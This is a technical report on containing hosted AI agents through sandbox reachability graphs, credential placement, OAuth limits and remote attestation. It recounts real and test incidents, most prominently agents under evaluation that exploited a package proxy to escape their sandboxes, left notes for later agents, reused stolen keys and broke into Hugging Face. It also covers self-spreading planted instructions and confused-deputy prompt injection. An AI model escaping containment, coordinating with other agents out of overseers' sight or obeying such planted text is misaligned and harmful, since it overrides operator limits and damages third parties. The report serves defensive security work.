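Companies usually judge each host on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that they also need to check what each host can contact, because an agent that takes over a service gains that service's connections.

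The graph below shows this for the example company. An arrow means one system can open a connection to another. The package proxy fetches software packages for the sandbox.

```
sandbox ---> code host
sandbox ---> ticket system
sandbox ---> package proxy

package proxy ---> package registries
package proxy ---> rest of the internet
package proxy ---> provider's internal systems
```

Let *F* be the set of services that the agent can direct to contact other systems on its behalf. The agent can reach a system if a path of arrows leads there from the sandbox and every service in between belongs to *F*. If each service does only its own job, *F* is empty and the agent can reach only the three hosts on its allowlist. If the agent takes over the package proxy, *F* contains the proxy, and the agent can reach everything the proxy can.

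| Situation | Reachable set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every service does only its own job | Code host, ticket system, package proxy | 3 |
| The package proxy fails | Those three, package registries, rest of the internet, provider's internal systems | 6 |
| The package proxy fails, but a firewall lets it contact only the registries | Code host, ticket system, package proxy, package registries | 4 |
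| The package proxy fails after the company has removed it from the allowlist | Code host, ticket system | 2 |

The count understates the change in the second row because "rest of the internet" counts as one entry. The first three rows have the same allowlist, so the company could not have told them apart by reading the allowlist.

GitLab recommends the firewall in the third row because a package proxy only needs to contact the registries it serves. It also recommends watching for unusual traffic and blocking the proxy's administrative functions, which programs don't need for downloading packages. More generally, GitLab advises companies to treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

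The fourth row describes access in phases. In Cloudflare's example, the customer's program opens the network, installs the packages and then blocks web traffic before the agent starts work. Vercel offers the same kind of switch. This works well if the agent knows at the start which packages it will need, but an agent doing code maintenance may find halfway through a repair that it needs a newer version of one. Closing the network also doesn't remove code that arrived while it was open, so a malicious package can act once the sandbox reconnects to the code host to deliver the agent's work.

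The graph simplifies two things that matter to the company. First, an arrow to a host covers everything the sandbox can do there, including with other people's accounts. An agent that can reach a public code host might be able to copy private code into a stranger's repository. CoSAI, an industry coalition, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it is allowed to do there, and sandboxing controls only the first.

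Second, a service can pass on the agent's work even when nothing has failed. For example, a new change request may start the company's automated tests, which run code the agent wrote on another machine. The reachable set in the first row then has at least four members and also includes whatever the test machine can contact.

### Two failures in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package proxy that could reach the internet. Although OpenAI ran these sandboxes itself, GitLab points out that hosted sandboxes have the same structure.

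According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy. They were online by 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, partly through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. The isolation relied on the assumption that code without a direct connection to the internet could not reach it, but the agents reached it by attacking the proxy, which was supposed to be part of the barrier.

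OpenAI had also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not influence each other. They could, even without a software flaw, because they shared a login for the proxy and could write files to it. From May onwards they left notes there for one another, some of which helped later agents get online. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's cache and used it to regain administrator access.

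After the agents' traffic made the proxy unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the agents got online the next day through a different flaw. On 20 July OpenAI began to connect its agents with the break-in. It then stopped the evaluation, required microVMs for everything in that research environment, blocked all outgoing traffic at first, and eventually removed the proxy from the environment. Removing the proxy deleted the arrow to it in the graph, which the earlier repairs had left in place.

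OpenAI also reported the flaws to JFrog, the proxy's developer, and helped test the patches. OpenAI's longer-term plan bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access and places two independent layers of network control around them. Some of these workloads may still use a service that supplies saved copies of web pages, so the new design also depends on a permitted service doing only what it was designed to do.

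The second case concerns an external provider. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. An agent could get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one without taking over the approved server. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server itself, so only permitted traffic passed through the filter. The flaw disproved the assumption that data sent to an approved server goes no further unless someone breaks into that server.

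Vercel had described this kind of risk two months earlier. Tuttle explained that its firewall checks the name of the requested host and lets most permitted traffic through without decrypting it. He warned that a trusted service could become a relay, and he counted every permitted destination as part of the security boundary. That is a fair description, but customers cannot inspect this boundary because they do not operate most of the servers they permit.

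According to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. Customers had no patch as of 13 October, but they could shorten their allowlists and keep secrets out of the sandbox to limit where an agent could send data and what it could leak.

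PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a changed third-party add-on could cause Docker Sandboxes to disclose a developer's keys to destinations the developer had not approved. Docker fixed the problem on 30 November. As in Vercel's case, no code had to escape from the microVM.

### Scoring a sandbox

Customers could compare products more easily if "sandbox" had an agreed meaning. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, published by The Reliability Engineering, argues that the word no longer guarantees anything and that calling something a sandbox should be a claim that evidence can disprove. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is an attempt to make such claims precise. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains how the taxonomy works.

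The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: host isolation, resource limits (on memory, for example), the file system, the network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | Unrestricted internet access |
| 1 | The code can ignore the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
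| 2 | Software that the code cannot bypass enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | A filtering proxy outside the sandbox |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nothing can undo it once it is in place | A permanent block on certain system calls |
| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely a customer can adjust each layer. The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. It treats data theft as addressed only if the file system, network and credentials each score at least 2, which makes sense because a thief needs only one weak point. A product that scores 4, 4 and 1 on these layers therefore fails, while one that scores 2, 2 and 2 passes.

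The taxonomy advises companies to stack several products and count the highest score at each layer. This rule is more doubtful, because one product can weaken another. For example, a sandbox without a network device scores 4 for its network, but a company that adds a credential proxy has to open a network path from the sandbox to the proxy, so the 4 no longer applies.

Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's evaluation environment from public information. He gave the network a 2 and gave credentials and control over actions a 0 or 1 each. He could not score isolation, resource limits or the file system, so he concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the design addressed data theft. But by his own scores the environment fails the rule, because a credentials score below 2 is a failure whatever the other scores are. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents held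 a shared login for the proxy, which makes the low credentials score more credible.

He also names two gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for responses to failed containment, such as automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen keys, and its logging layer measures whether records exist, not how soon a person acts on them. For example, in the OpenAI case, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop.

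The strength scores omit other information that an organisation with an external runner needs. They rate the barrier around a sandbox but not what the code can reach beyond it. Two sandboxes with the same filter get the same network score even if only one can reach a package proxy with open internet access. The scores also cover only attacks by the code inside the sandbox. A microVM counts as an example of level 4 even if the provider has not patched the host or the provider's staff can read the microVM's memory.

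The 26 product scores are also provisional, because nearly all of them are inferences from documentation. The project supplies a test program that customers can run in a real sandbox. Its results are better evidence, but any test that runs inside the sandbox has the same limits that Pluto Security's researchers faced.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, mainly evaluates other people's arguments on this question. He begins by criticizing OpenAI's handling of its incident. An internal team saw an agent posting notes in late May, but OpenAI acted only when the traffic crashed the proxy in early July. It then rebuilt the machine without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. He adds that Anthropic has found similar incidents in its own evaluations. A reader could conclude from this evidence alone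 that sandboxing works and that these companies did it badly.

Another part of the essay, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is harder to answer in that way. Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He calls this "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Here, one half is text that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. He suggests that personal agents could pass it on through email, Slack or shared documents instead of a cache. OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread such instructions, although Green knows of no case outside testing.

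The instructions would spread through services that the agents are supposed to use, even if every sandbox had perfect isolation and every allowlist worked as written.

Whether planted messages keep spreading depends on the number of other agents that read each one, *n*, and the probability that each reader obeys, *p*. Each hijacked agent hijacks *np* others on average. For example, if 20 agents read a message and 10% obey, the average is 2, so the number of new victims doubles with each round. If only five agents read it, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. These figures are illustrative, and real values would vary between settings.

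The strongest case for sandboxing is that a careful designer could have expected everything the OpenAI agents did. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery concluded that the behaviour was predictable and that the sandbox should have contained it. ProjectDiscovery's own benchmark agents had repeatedly found unintended routes, including other test containers and secrets left in accessible files. Coder's chief executive also thinks that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome.

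This seems right for the package proxy. OpenAI could have stopped the agents from writing to it and limited what it could contact, and its later changes went further. The argument is weaker for a worm. A company can remove a shared cache, but a maintenance agent needs to read and update tickets to do its work.

GitLab offers a defence that also covers worms, citing OpenAI's observation that agents can still use only the privileges they obtain and the systems they can contact. A hijacked agent in a tight sandbox can therefore do little harm, even if nothing prevented the hijacking. But companies keep loosening the limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that better safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the access the company grants. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service,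 access it would have refused a year earlier.

Other defences are meant to lower *p*, the chance that an agent obeys a planted message. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for, and some are preliminary. They measure an agent's own tendency to break rules, which may differ from its tendency to obey a planted message.

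The example company can reduce *n* directly. Its agent needs to read whatever customers write in tickets, but it rarely needs to write free text. If the company only lets the agent set a status and add a link to the change request, a hijacked agent has much less room to leave instructions in the ticket for the next agent.

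## Credentials and tool access

Instructions to the model cannot guarantee that the agent will only set a ticket's status and add a link, so something outside the model has to block every other request. The limit can be built into the credential (the password, key or token that gives access to the ticket system) or enforced by a program between the agent and the credential. How well either approach works depends on which machine stores the credential and who operates that machine.

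### Three places to keep a secret

Suppose the agent has repaired the failing test and wants to push its branch to the code host.

The simplest design puts the secret in the sandbox. The company saves a token in its settings at the provider, and the control plane copies it into the sandbox as an environment variable when the session starts. When the agent runs `git push`, Git reads the token and sends it to the code host with the changes. Any other program in the sandbox can read the same variable, including a package the agent has just installed. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that most production deployments kept tokens with the agent. Secrets also get into sandboxes by accident. Anthropic lists ten kinds of file to remove before giving an agent even read-only access to a code directory, including the settings files where package managers store login tokens.

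With a credential proxy, Git sends its request without a token. The proxy checks that the company has approved the destination, adds the token, forwards the request to the code host and returns the reply. The proxy has to decrypt the request to add the token, so the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the code host's. Anthropic warns that some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The network therefore has to block or redirect those connections. A hostile package has no token to steal, but during the session the proxy will also add the token to the package's requests.

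The company can also run the tool itself, as a small service on its own network that offers one operation, such as `open_change_request(branch, title, patch)`. The harness passes the agent's request to the service. The service checks that the branch name starts with `agent/` and that the patch doesn't change the automated jobs, then pushes the change with a token that never leaves the company. If the service runs on a private network, the provider needs a way to reach it. Anthropic's MCP tunnels, which VentureBeat described as a research preview, use a gateway inside the company's network that opens only outbound connections.

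The range of requests a tool accepts matters more than where the tool runs. A tool that accepts any Git command gives the agent about as much power as a proxy does. The tool also has to authenticate its caller, so the provider's harness needs a credential for it. Someone who stole that credential could make only the requests the tool accepts.

| Placement | Who could copy the secret | Who could use it without copying it | Who runs the proxy |
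|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the sandbox | Any program in the sandbox; the provider | The same parties | There is no proxy |
| Credential proxy adds the secret | The proxy's operator, and anyone who breaks into the proxy | Any program in the sandbox, and the provider, for requests the proxy approves | The provider, the organisation or a third company |
| Organisation keeps the tool | People and programs inside the organisation | The agent and the provider, for requests the tool accepts | The organisation, whose tool does the proxy's job |

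### When the provider runs the proxy

Moving the token from the sandbox to the provider's proxy prevents programs in the sandbox from copying it, so the company relies only on the provider to keep it secret. This is an improvement, but the provider's store now holds many customers' tokens, which makes it much more valuable to a thief than any one sandbox.

An October 2026 breach at OpenCode, a widely used open-source coding agent, followed this pattern. OpenCode's Console service lets a team share access to AI models. It stores the team's keys and adds them to requests so that members never see them, which protects the keys from careless members but not from a break-in at OpenCode. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), someone gained access on 16 October to an old system that OpenCode was about to retire. OpenCode said the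 incident affected 1.4% of Console users and that the intruder may have obtained their keys for outside model providers. Users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

A company can run the proxy itself. In Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, the customer is responsible for protecting credentials inside the sandbox. Red Hat does this with OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that adds keys at the network boundary. OpenShell also identifies which program is making a connection, so a rule can let the agent's own program contact the code host and refuse `curl`, a general download tool. Red Hat's claim that even a compromised agent then has nothing to steal is true only of the keys, because the source code and the tickets are still in the sandbox.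 A malicious script might also get around the program rule by starting the approved program and having it send the request.

If the company rents the sandbox but runs the proxy, the sandbox provider can still send requests through the proxy from the sandbox. However, the provider cannot keep the token, and the company can read the proxy's log and shut it down at any time. A stricter design releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

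### What a token can limit

An ordinary API key works for anyone who presents it until somebody cancels it. In OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another, an authorisation server issues tokens and can restrict them in several ways.

A token's scope lists what its holder may do. The example company would choose a token that can write code and open change requests in one repository. But scopes are often too coarse. On many code hosts, a token that can push to other branches can also push to the main branch, so the company still needs its branch rule.

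A token's audience is the service that should accept it. If the ticket vendor's tool server receives a token whose audience is the ticket system, a dishonest employee at the vendor cannot use it at the code host, as long as the code host checks the audience.

RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines how to exchange one token for another. The harness sends the authorisation server an existing token and requests a new one with a given scope and audience. The new token can identify both the person who delegated the work and, in an `act` claim, the party acting for them. The code host's log can then show that the maintenance agent made a change on behalf of a particular developer, instead of recording the change as the developer's own. Under the standard, the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one.

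Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that each hand-over must narrow the permitted actions, so that no subagent ends up with more authority than the original person granted. They find that OAuth handles one hand-over well, but that no deployed standard can verify a longer chain, such as an agent that delegates to a subagent that calls a tool. Many companies do not yet use OAuth even for a single hand-over. The paper cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running their agents on shared API keys, which cannot show which agent did what. One reason is that some services still do not support OAuth, so tools that connect to them need long-term keys (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

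The third limit is the token's lifetime. A 90-day token lasts

90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes,

so a thief who copies it on the first day can use it for up to 129,600 / 15 = 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. This assumes that nobody cancels the token early and that the thief cannot get another one.

The second assumption fails if an intruder controls the runner. An agent that works for hours needs a new token every 15 minutes, so the runner must be able to request one, and an intruder on the runner can make the same request. The table below assumes that the intruder arrives on the day the company issues the 90-day token, and that nobody cancels or renews it.

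| How long the intruder can renew tokens | Access with 15-minute tokens | Access with the 90-day token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15 minutes | 90 days | 8,640 |
| 1 day | 1 day and up to 15 minutes | 90 days | About 89 |
| 10 days | 10 days and up to 15 minutes | 90 days | About 9 |
| 90 days | 90 days and up to 15 minutes | 90 days | About 1 |

The tokens' short lifetime helps only after the intrusion ends, when every stolen copy expires within 15 minutes of the last renewal and nobody has to find them. The company benefits more if its own service issues the tokens and stops issuing them when the task ends, because it can then cut off a runner it no longer trusts.

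Even a token that expires in 15 minutes needs a narrow scope, because an automated attacker may be able to do most of what the token permits before it expires. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes intrusions with ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to plan and carry out attacks. Microsoft saw one agent go from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. In a case from Google, attackers using similar tools went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

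A token can be made useless to anyone who lacks a matching private key. Under RFC 8705 (2020), the program requesting the token identifies itself with a certificate, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of that certificate in the token. The code host accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. RFC 9449 (2023) achieves a similar result without certificates. The program signs a short proof for each request, covering the method, address and time, and the code host checks the signature against the key identified in the token.

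Binding a token to a private key stops a thief who finds only the token, for example in a log file. It does little against an intruder who controls the sandbox if the key is stored there as a file, because the intruder can copy both. If the key is in separate hardware or behind a proxy, the intruder cannot copy it but can still use it to sign requests. RFC 9449 lets a server require each proof to include a recent value that the server chose. This prevents the intruder from signing proofs in advance for later use, but they can still make requests for as long as they control the sandbox.

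### The confused deputy

All these limits address tokens that someone else obtains or that grant too much access, but they do not help when the right program sends a harmful request that its token permits. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

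The customer had no permission to access the billing file and stole no password, and the permission check worked correctly. The failure occurred because the compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer who may not write to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

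An agent that reads hostile text is in the compiler's position. A customer of the example company might write in a ticket that the bug depends on a settings file in the private repository, and ask for a copy of that file in the reply. The customer can write tickets but cannot read the repository, while the agent can do both. If the agent complies, its read is authorised at the code host and its comment is authorised in the ticket system. The compiler at least received the file name as a separate input, whereas a model receives the company's instructions and the customer's text in one stream. Even the repository can contain hostile text. Anthropic gives the example of a README file with unusual instructions that the agent adopts as its own.

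A credential proxy does not solve this and can act as a second confused deputy, since it adds the company's token to any approved request with no information about who prompted it. Hardy's remedy applies in part. The harness cannot trace a request to the sentence that led the model to make it, but it can identify the ticket that started the session. It can therefore exchange its broad token for one that covers only that ticket and the relevant repository, so a hijacked agent can't reach other customers' tickets or other teams' code.

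An agent that has only the access its task requires can still copy a settings file into a ticket if the task requires access to both. Letting the agent write only a status and a link to the ticket would prevent this, provided that the ticket tool builds the link itself from the change request number. If the agent could supply any address, it could put a password in the address.

### CodeRabbit, Smithery and Salesloft Drift

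In each of three cases from 2025, customers had given an outside service authority over their systems, and a single weakness at the service put many customers at risk.

CodeRabbit uses AI to review proposed code changes. Customers install it on GitHub and give it read and write access to the repositories they choose. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a test attack that Amiet and his colleagues at Kudelski Security carried out in January 2025. CodeRabbit ran the code checker Rubocop on customers' changes. Rubocop takes its settings from the repository it checks, and those settings can make it load more code. Amiet opened a pull request containing a script that sent the server's environment variables to a machine he controlled. CodeRabbit ran the script and posted a review comment warning that the change was a critical security risk.

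One variable held the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app, which had permission to write code, issues and change requests. Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times. The "1M repositories" in the full title of Amiet's post is CodeRabbit's own count, and Amiet notes that it probably includes repositories on other platforms, so the key would have given access to fewer than that. By his account, an access token made with the key lasted 10 minutes at most, but anyone with the key could keep making new ones. However, the app had no permission to edit the files that control GitHub's automated jobs, so a thief could not have changed those directly.

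CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced its credentials within three hours and moved Rubocop into its sandbox within 12 hours. The sandbox already existed, but Rubocop was the one tool that ran outside it. CodeRabbit found no sign that anyone else had gained access, though customers have only the company's own investigation to rely on.

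Smithery hosts MCP tool servers that developers would otherwise have to run themselves. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery's build system let each contributor name the directory to build from. They entered `..`, the directory one level up, and the system copied its own home directory into their build. As with Hardy's compiler, an outsider supplied a name and a program opened it with its own permissions.

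The directory contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company on which Smithery ran its servers. Smithery's build system needed the token to store software images, but it could also run commands on machines belonging to 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers. The researchers recorded traffic arriving at one of these servers and found a client's API key. They estimate that the method could have exposed the secrets of thousands of clients, but they stopped after the demonstration. They reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A token limited to storing images would have prevented the researchers from reaching the running servers, but not from reading the home directory.

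The third case was a real theft. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, connected to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that an attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data, then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers.

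On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens, including refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. The attacker had stolen refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have ended the access. The repair was too narrow. Google confirmed on 28 August that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

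Salesloft later traced the theft to its GitHub account, which the attacker had accessed between March and June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). From there the attacker reached Drift's AWS environment, which held the tokens. Salesforce itself had no flaw, so customers could not have found this path by examining it. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (SpecterOps, 2025) argues that customers who enabled Drift had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way.

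### Similar cases in 2026

A theft in June 2026 closely resembled the Drift theft. *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that attackers used an old testing credential to enter the systems of Klue, another company whose product connects to Salesforce. Klue had stopped using the credential but never disabled it. The attackers added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Qodo, a code-review company that competes with CodeRabbit, also had security flaws. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes obtaining an administrator key for Qodo's AWS account and finding a way to write to its customers' repositories.

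Companies that sell runners face the same risk from their own suppliers. In April 2026 Vercel disclosed that attackers had entered some of its internal systems through an employee's third-party AI tool. Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers used valid OAuth permissions and reached environment variables not marked as sensitive. The tool's maker, Context.ai, had stored users' tokens in its cloud, and thieves took some of them. Arcade (2026) calls this a confused-deputy problem, but that seems to be the wrong name for the theft itself, because a thief who uses a stolen token directly has not tricked a program into misusing its authority. Binding the token to a key might have stopped such a thief, but it would not have prevented the problem at Tymshare.

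In October 2026, attackers targeted the platforms where developers run their applications. The security company Wiz counted at least nine affected platforms that month, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). These platforms host all kinds of software, not only agents, but they hold customers' secrets, as a hosted runner does when the token is in the sandbox.

According to Railway's report, as described in Inc. Russia, attackers used a flaw in the company's build system to get internal credentials and copied part of its source code, in which they found a second weakness. This gave them what they needed to decrypt customers' environment variables. Encryption had protected these stored secrets only as long as nobody obtained Railway's own keys. Railway estimated that at most 1.85% of workspaces, nearly 100,000, were vulnerable to this decryption. It also said that the attack exposed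 tokens belonging to 1,852 accounts, including GitHub tokens and agents' keys. Someone used stolen credentials to run up about $740,000 in charges at AI services, which Railway promised to cover if those services would not.

At Northflank, another such platform, the response took longer than a short-lived token would have lasted. The timeline on Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) starts with an alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. Northflank applied a first patch at 12:02, and at 13:40, almost two hours after the alert, it told customers to replace their secrets. Soon afterwards several customers confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Customers also had to cancel each old key at the service that issued it because, as menow.fr's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* points out, changing the value stored at Northflank leaves the old key working.

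Providers can make the same mistake with their own credentials. Zeabur, a small hosting platform, suffered breaches in August and October. Zeabur said credentials stolen in August may have enabled the second breach, which affected 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment-variable records, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). The company will close at the end of December.

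The example company can take the cheapest precautions against this kind of breach at the services that issue its keys. After the OpenCode breach, Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock told Global Security Mag that he recommended a separate key for each project, with a spending cap set at the model provider. A thief who breaks into the runner cannot use the stolen key to raise that cap unless the key has permission to change account settings.

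## Attestation: checking what the runner is running

A spending cap limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Remote attestation lets the company check a runner's software before giving it a key, so that it can avoid giving one to a runner that someone has tampered with. The check depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine. A confidential VM is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that with a TEE, the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The company can then trust the manufacturer for some properties instead of the provider.

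### From a random number to a released key

*RFC 9334*, an internet architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in attestation. The table applies them to a case where the example company keeps its repository token in its own key service and rents a confidential VM for the agent.

| Role | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The confidential VM |
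| Verifier | Compares the evidence with approved values | A program the company runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The company's key service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | AMD, which made the processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved values | AMD, the provider and the company, each for its own software |

The token reaches the agent's machine in five steps:

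1. The provider starts the VM. The processor first computes a hash of the VM's initial contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. This hash is the first measurement. Each layer of software then measures the next layer before starting it.
2. The VM asks for the token, and the verifier replies with a nonce, a fresh random number.
3. Software in the VM creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that covers the first measurement, the nonce and the public key. The VM sends this report to the verifier along with the measurements of the later layers.
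4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD processor and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the token with the VM's public key and sends it. The provider's network carries the message, but only the VM can decrypt it.

A common way to record the later layers is to keep one running value, *m*, and update it for each new component *c*:

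*m*(new) = hash(*m*(old), hash(*c*)).

If someone alters one component, every later value of *m* changes, and software that starts afterwards cannot restore the expected value. If a dishonest administrator replaced the harness with a version that skips the approval check, the final value would not match the expected one, and the key service would withhold the token.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the provider could save a report from an approved VM and present it later for an altered VM. The public key stops an intruder from using a genuine report from an approved VM to have the token sent to another machine.

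The nonce proves only that the processor signed the report after the verifier chose the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements may be much older, for example when a machine takes them at startup and stores them until a verifier requests them. The machine's state can also change immediately after the signature. The company therefore gets recent evidence about how the VM started, which is weaker than evidence about what it is doing now.

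### Who supplies the approved values

The fourth step is only as reliable as the list of approved values. If the provider supplies both the harness and its approved hash, a match proves only that the provider is running the program it said it would run. An administrator therefore can't secretly alter the program for one customer, but the check won't detect a back door that the provider put in every customer's version.

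To rule out a back door, someone outside the provider has to examine the source code and check that it produces the hash. A reproducible build makes this possible because the same source always produces exactly the same program, so an auditor can compute the hash independently. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers AI models in confidential containers, says the parties do not need unrestricted access to each other's code and can instead agree on signed software, measured builds and the conditions for releasing keys. It adds that high-assurance deployments may still need a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build.

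In NVIDIA's arrangement, the model's owner defines which measurements are acceptable, and a separate key-release authority holds those values and checks the evidence. The machines' operator does neither. The example company should follow the same principle for its token, because using a verifier run by the provider would mean trusting the provider's word again. NVIDIA warns that its design does not protect against a compromised administrator at the key-release authority, so the company has to guard its own verifier as carefully as the token.

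Each security patch changes the measurements, so the company must add the new values to its approved list before the patched runner can get its token. If it leaves the old values on the list, someone at the provider could start an older version with a known flaw and still pass attestation.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential VM

Bodea and colleagues found the obvious design, one confidential VM per agent, too slow and wasteful for a busy service. In their tests, a confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one host. A standard confidential VM also leaves graphics processor (GPU) memory exposed and gives all the code inside it the same privileges.

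The Omega system puts many agents in one confidential VM and separates them with the privilege levels of AMD's processors, where the lowest-numbered level has the most authority.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Measures the other software as it starts and sets the memory permissions of the levels below it |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Controls storage, network and GPU access; starts agents and checks their tool calls |
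| 2 | Agents and the model service | Run the tasks and generate the model's replies |

Code at level 2 cannot read or change the memory of the other two levels. The agents all share level 2, so the platform gives each one a separate memory space. They have no direct network access, so every request goes through the platform. Sharing a VM saves resources but weakens the separation between agents, because an agent that defeats the platform might reach every other agent in the same VM. The example company should therefore ask whether its confidential VM also holds other customers' agents.

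The model runs on an NVIDIA GPU with its own confidential mode. The platform checks an attestation from the GPU, then opens an encrypted channel for the model's weights, prompts and replies. The GPU rejects requests from outside that channel. This protects the whole loop from the host, but only if the model can run there. Bodea and colleagues used Llama, whose weights anyone can download. If the example company calls a closed model over the internet, the source code in its prompts still leaves the confidential VM.

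Measuring all of this for every request would take too long, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The platform takes 8.3 seconds to attest, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while the input and output of one request take about 0.2 seconds. Omega measures the first three once and reuses the results. For each request it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the stored measurements in a new report. If the software stays the same, 100 requests without reuse would need

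100 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) = 2,570 seconds,

or about 43 minutes. With reuse, they need

8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 45.5 seconds.

This saving makes the reports less current. The hundredth report contains a new measurement of the input and result, but it reuses the platform measurement from the first report, which has since aged by however long the agent has been working.

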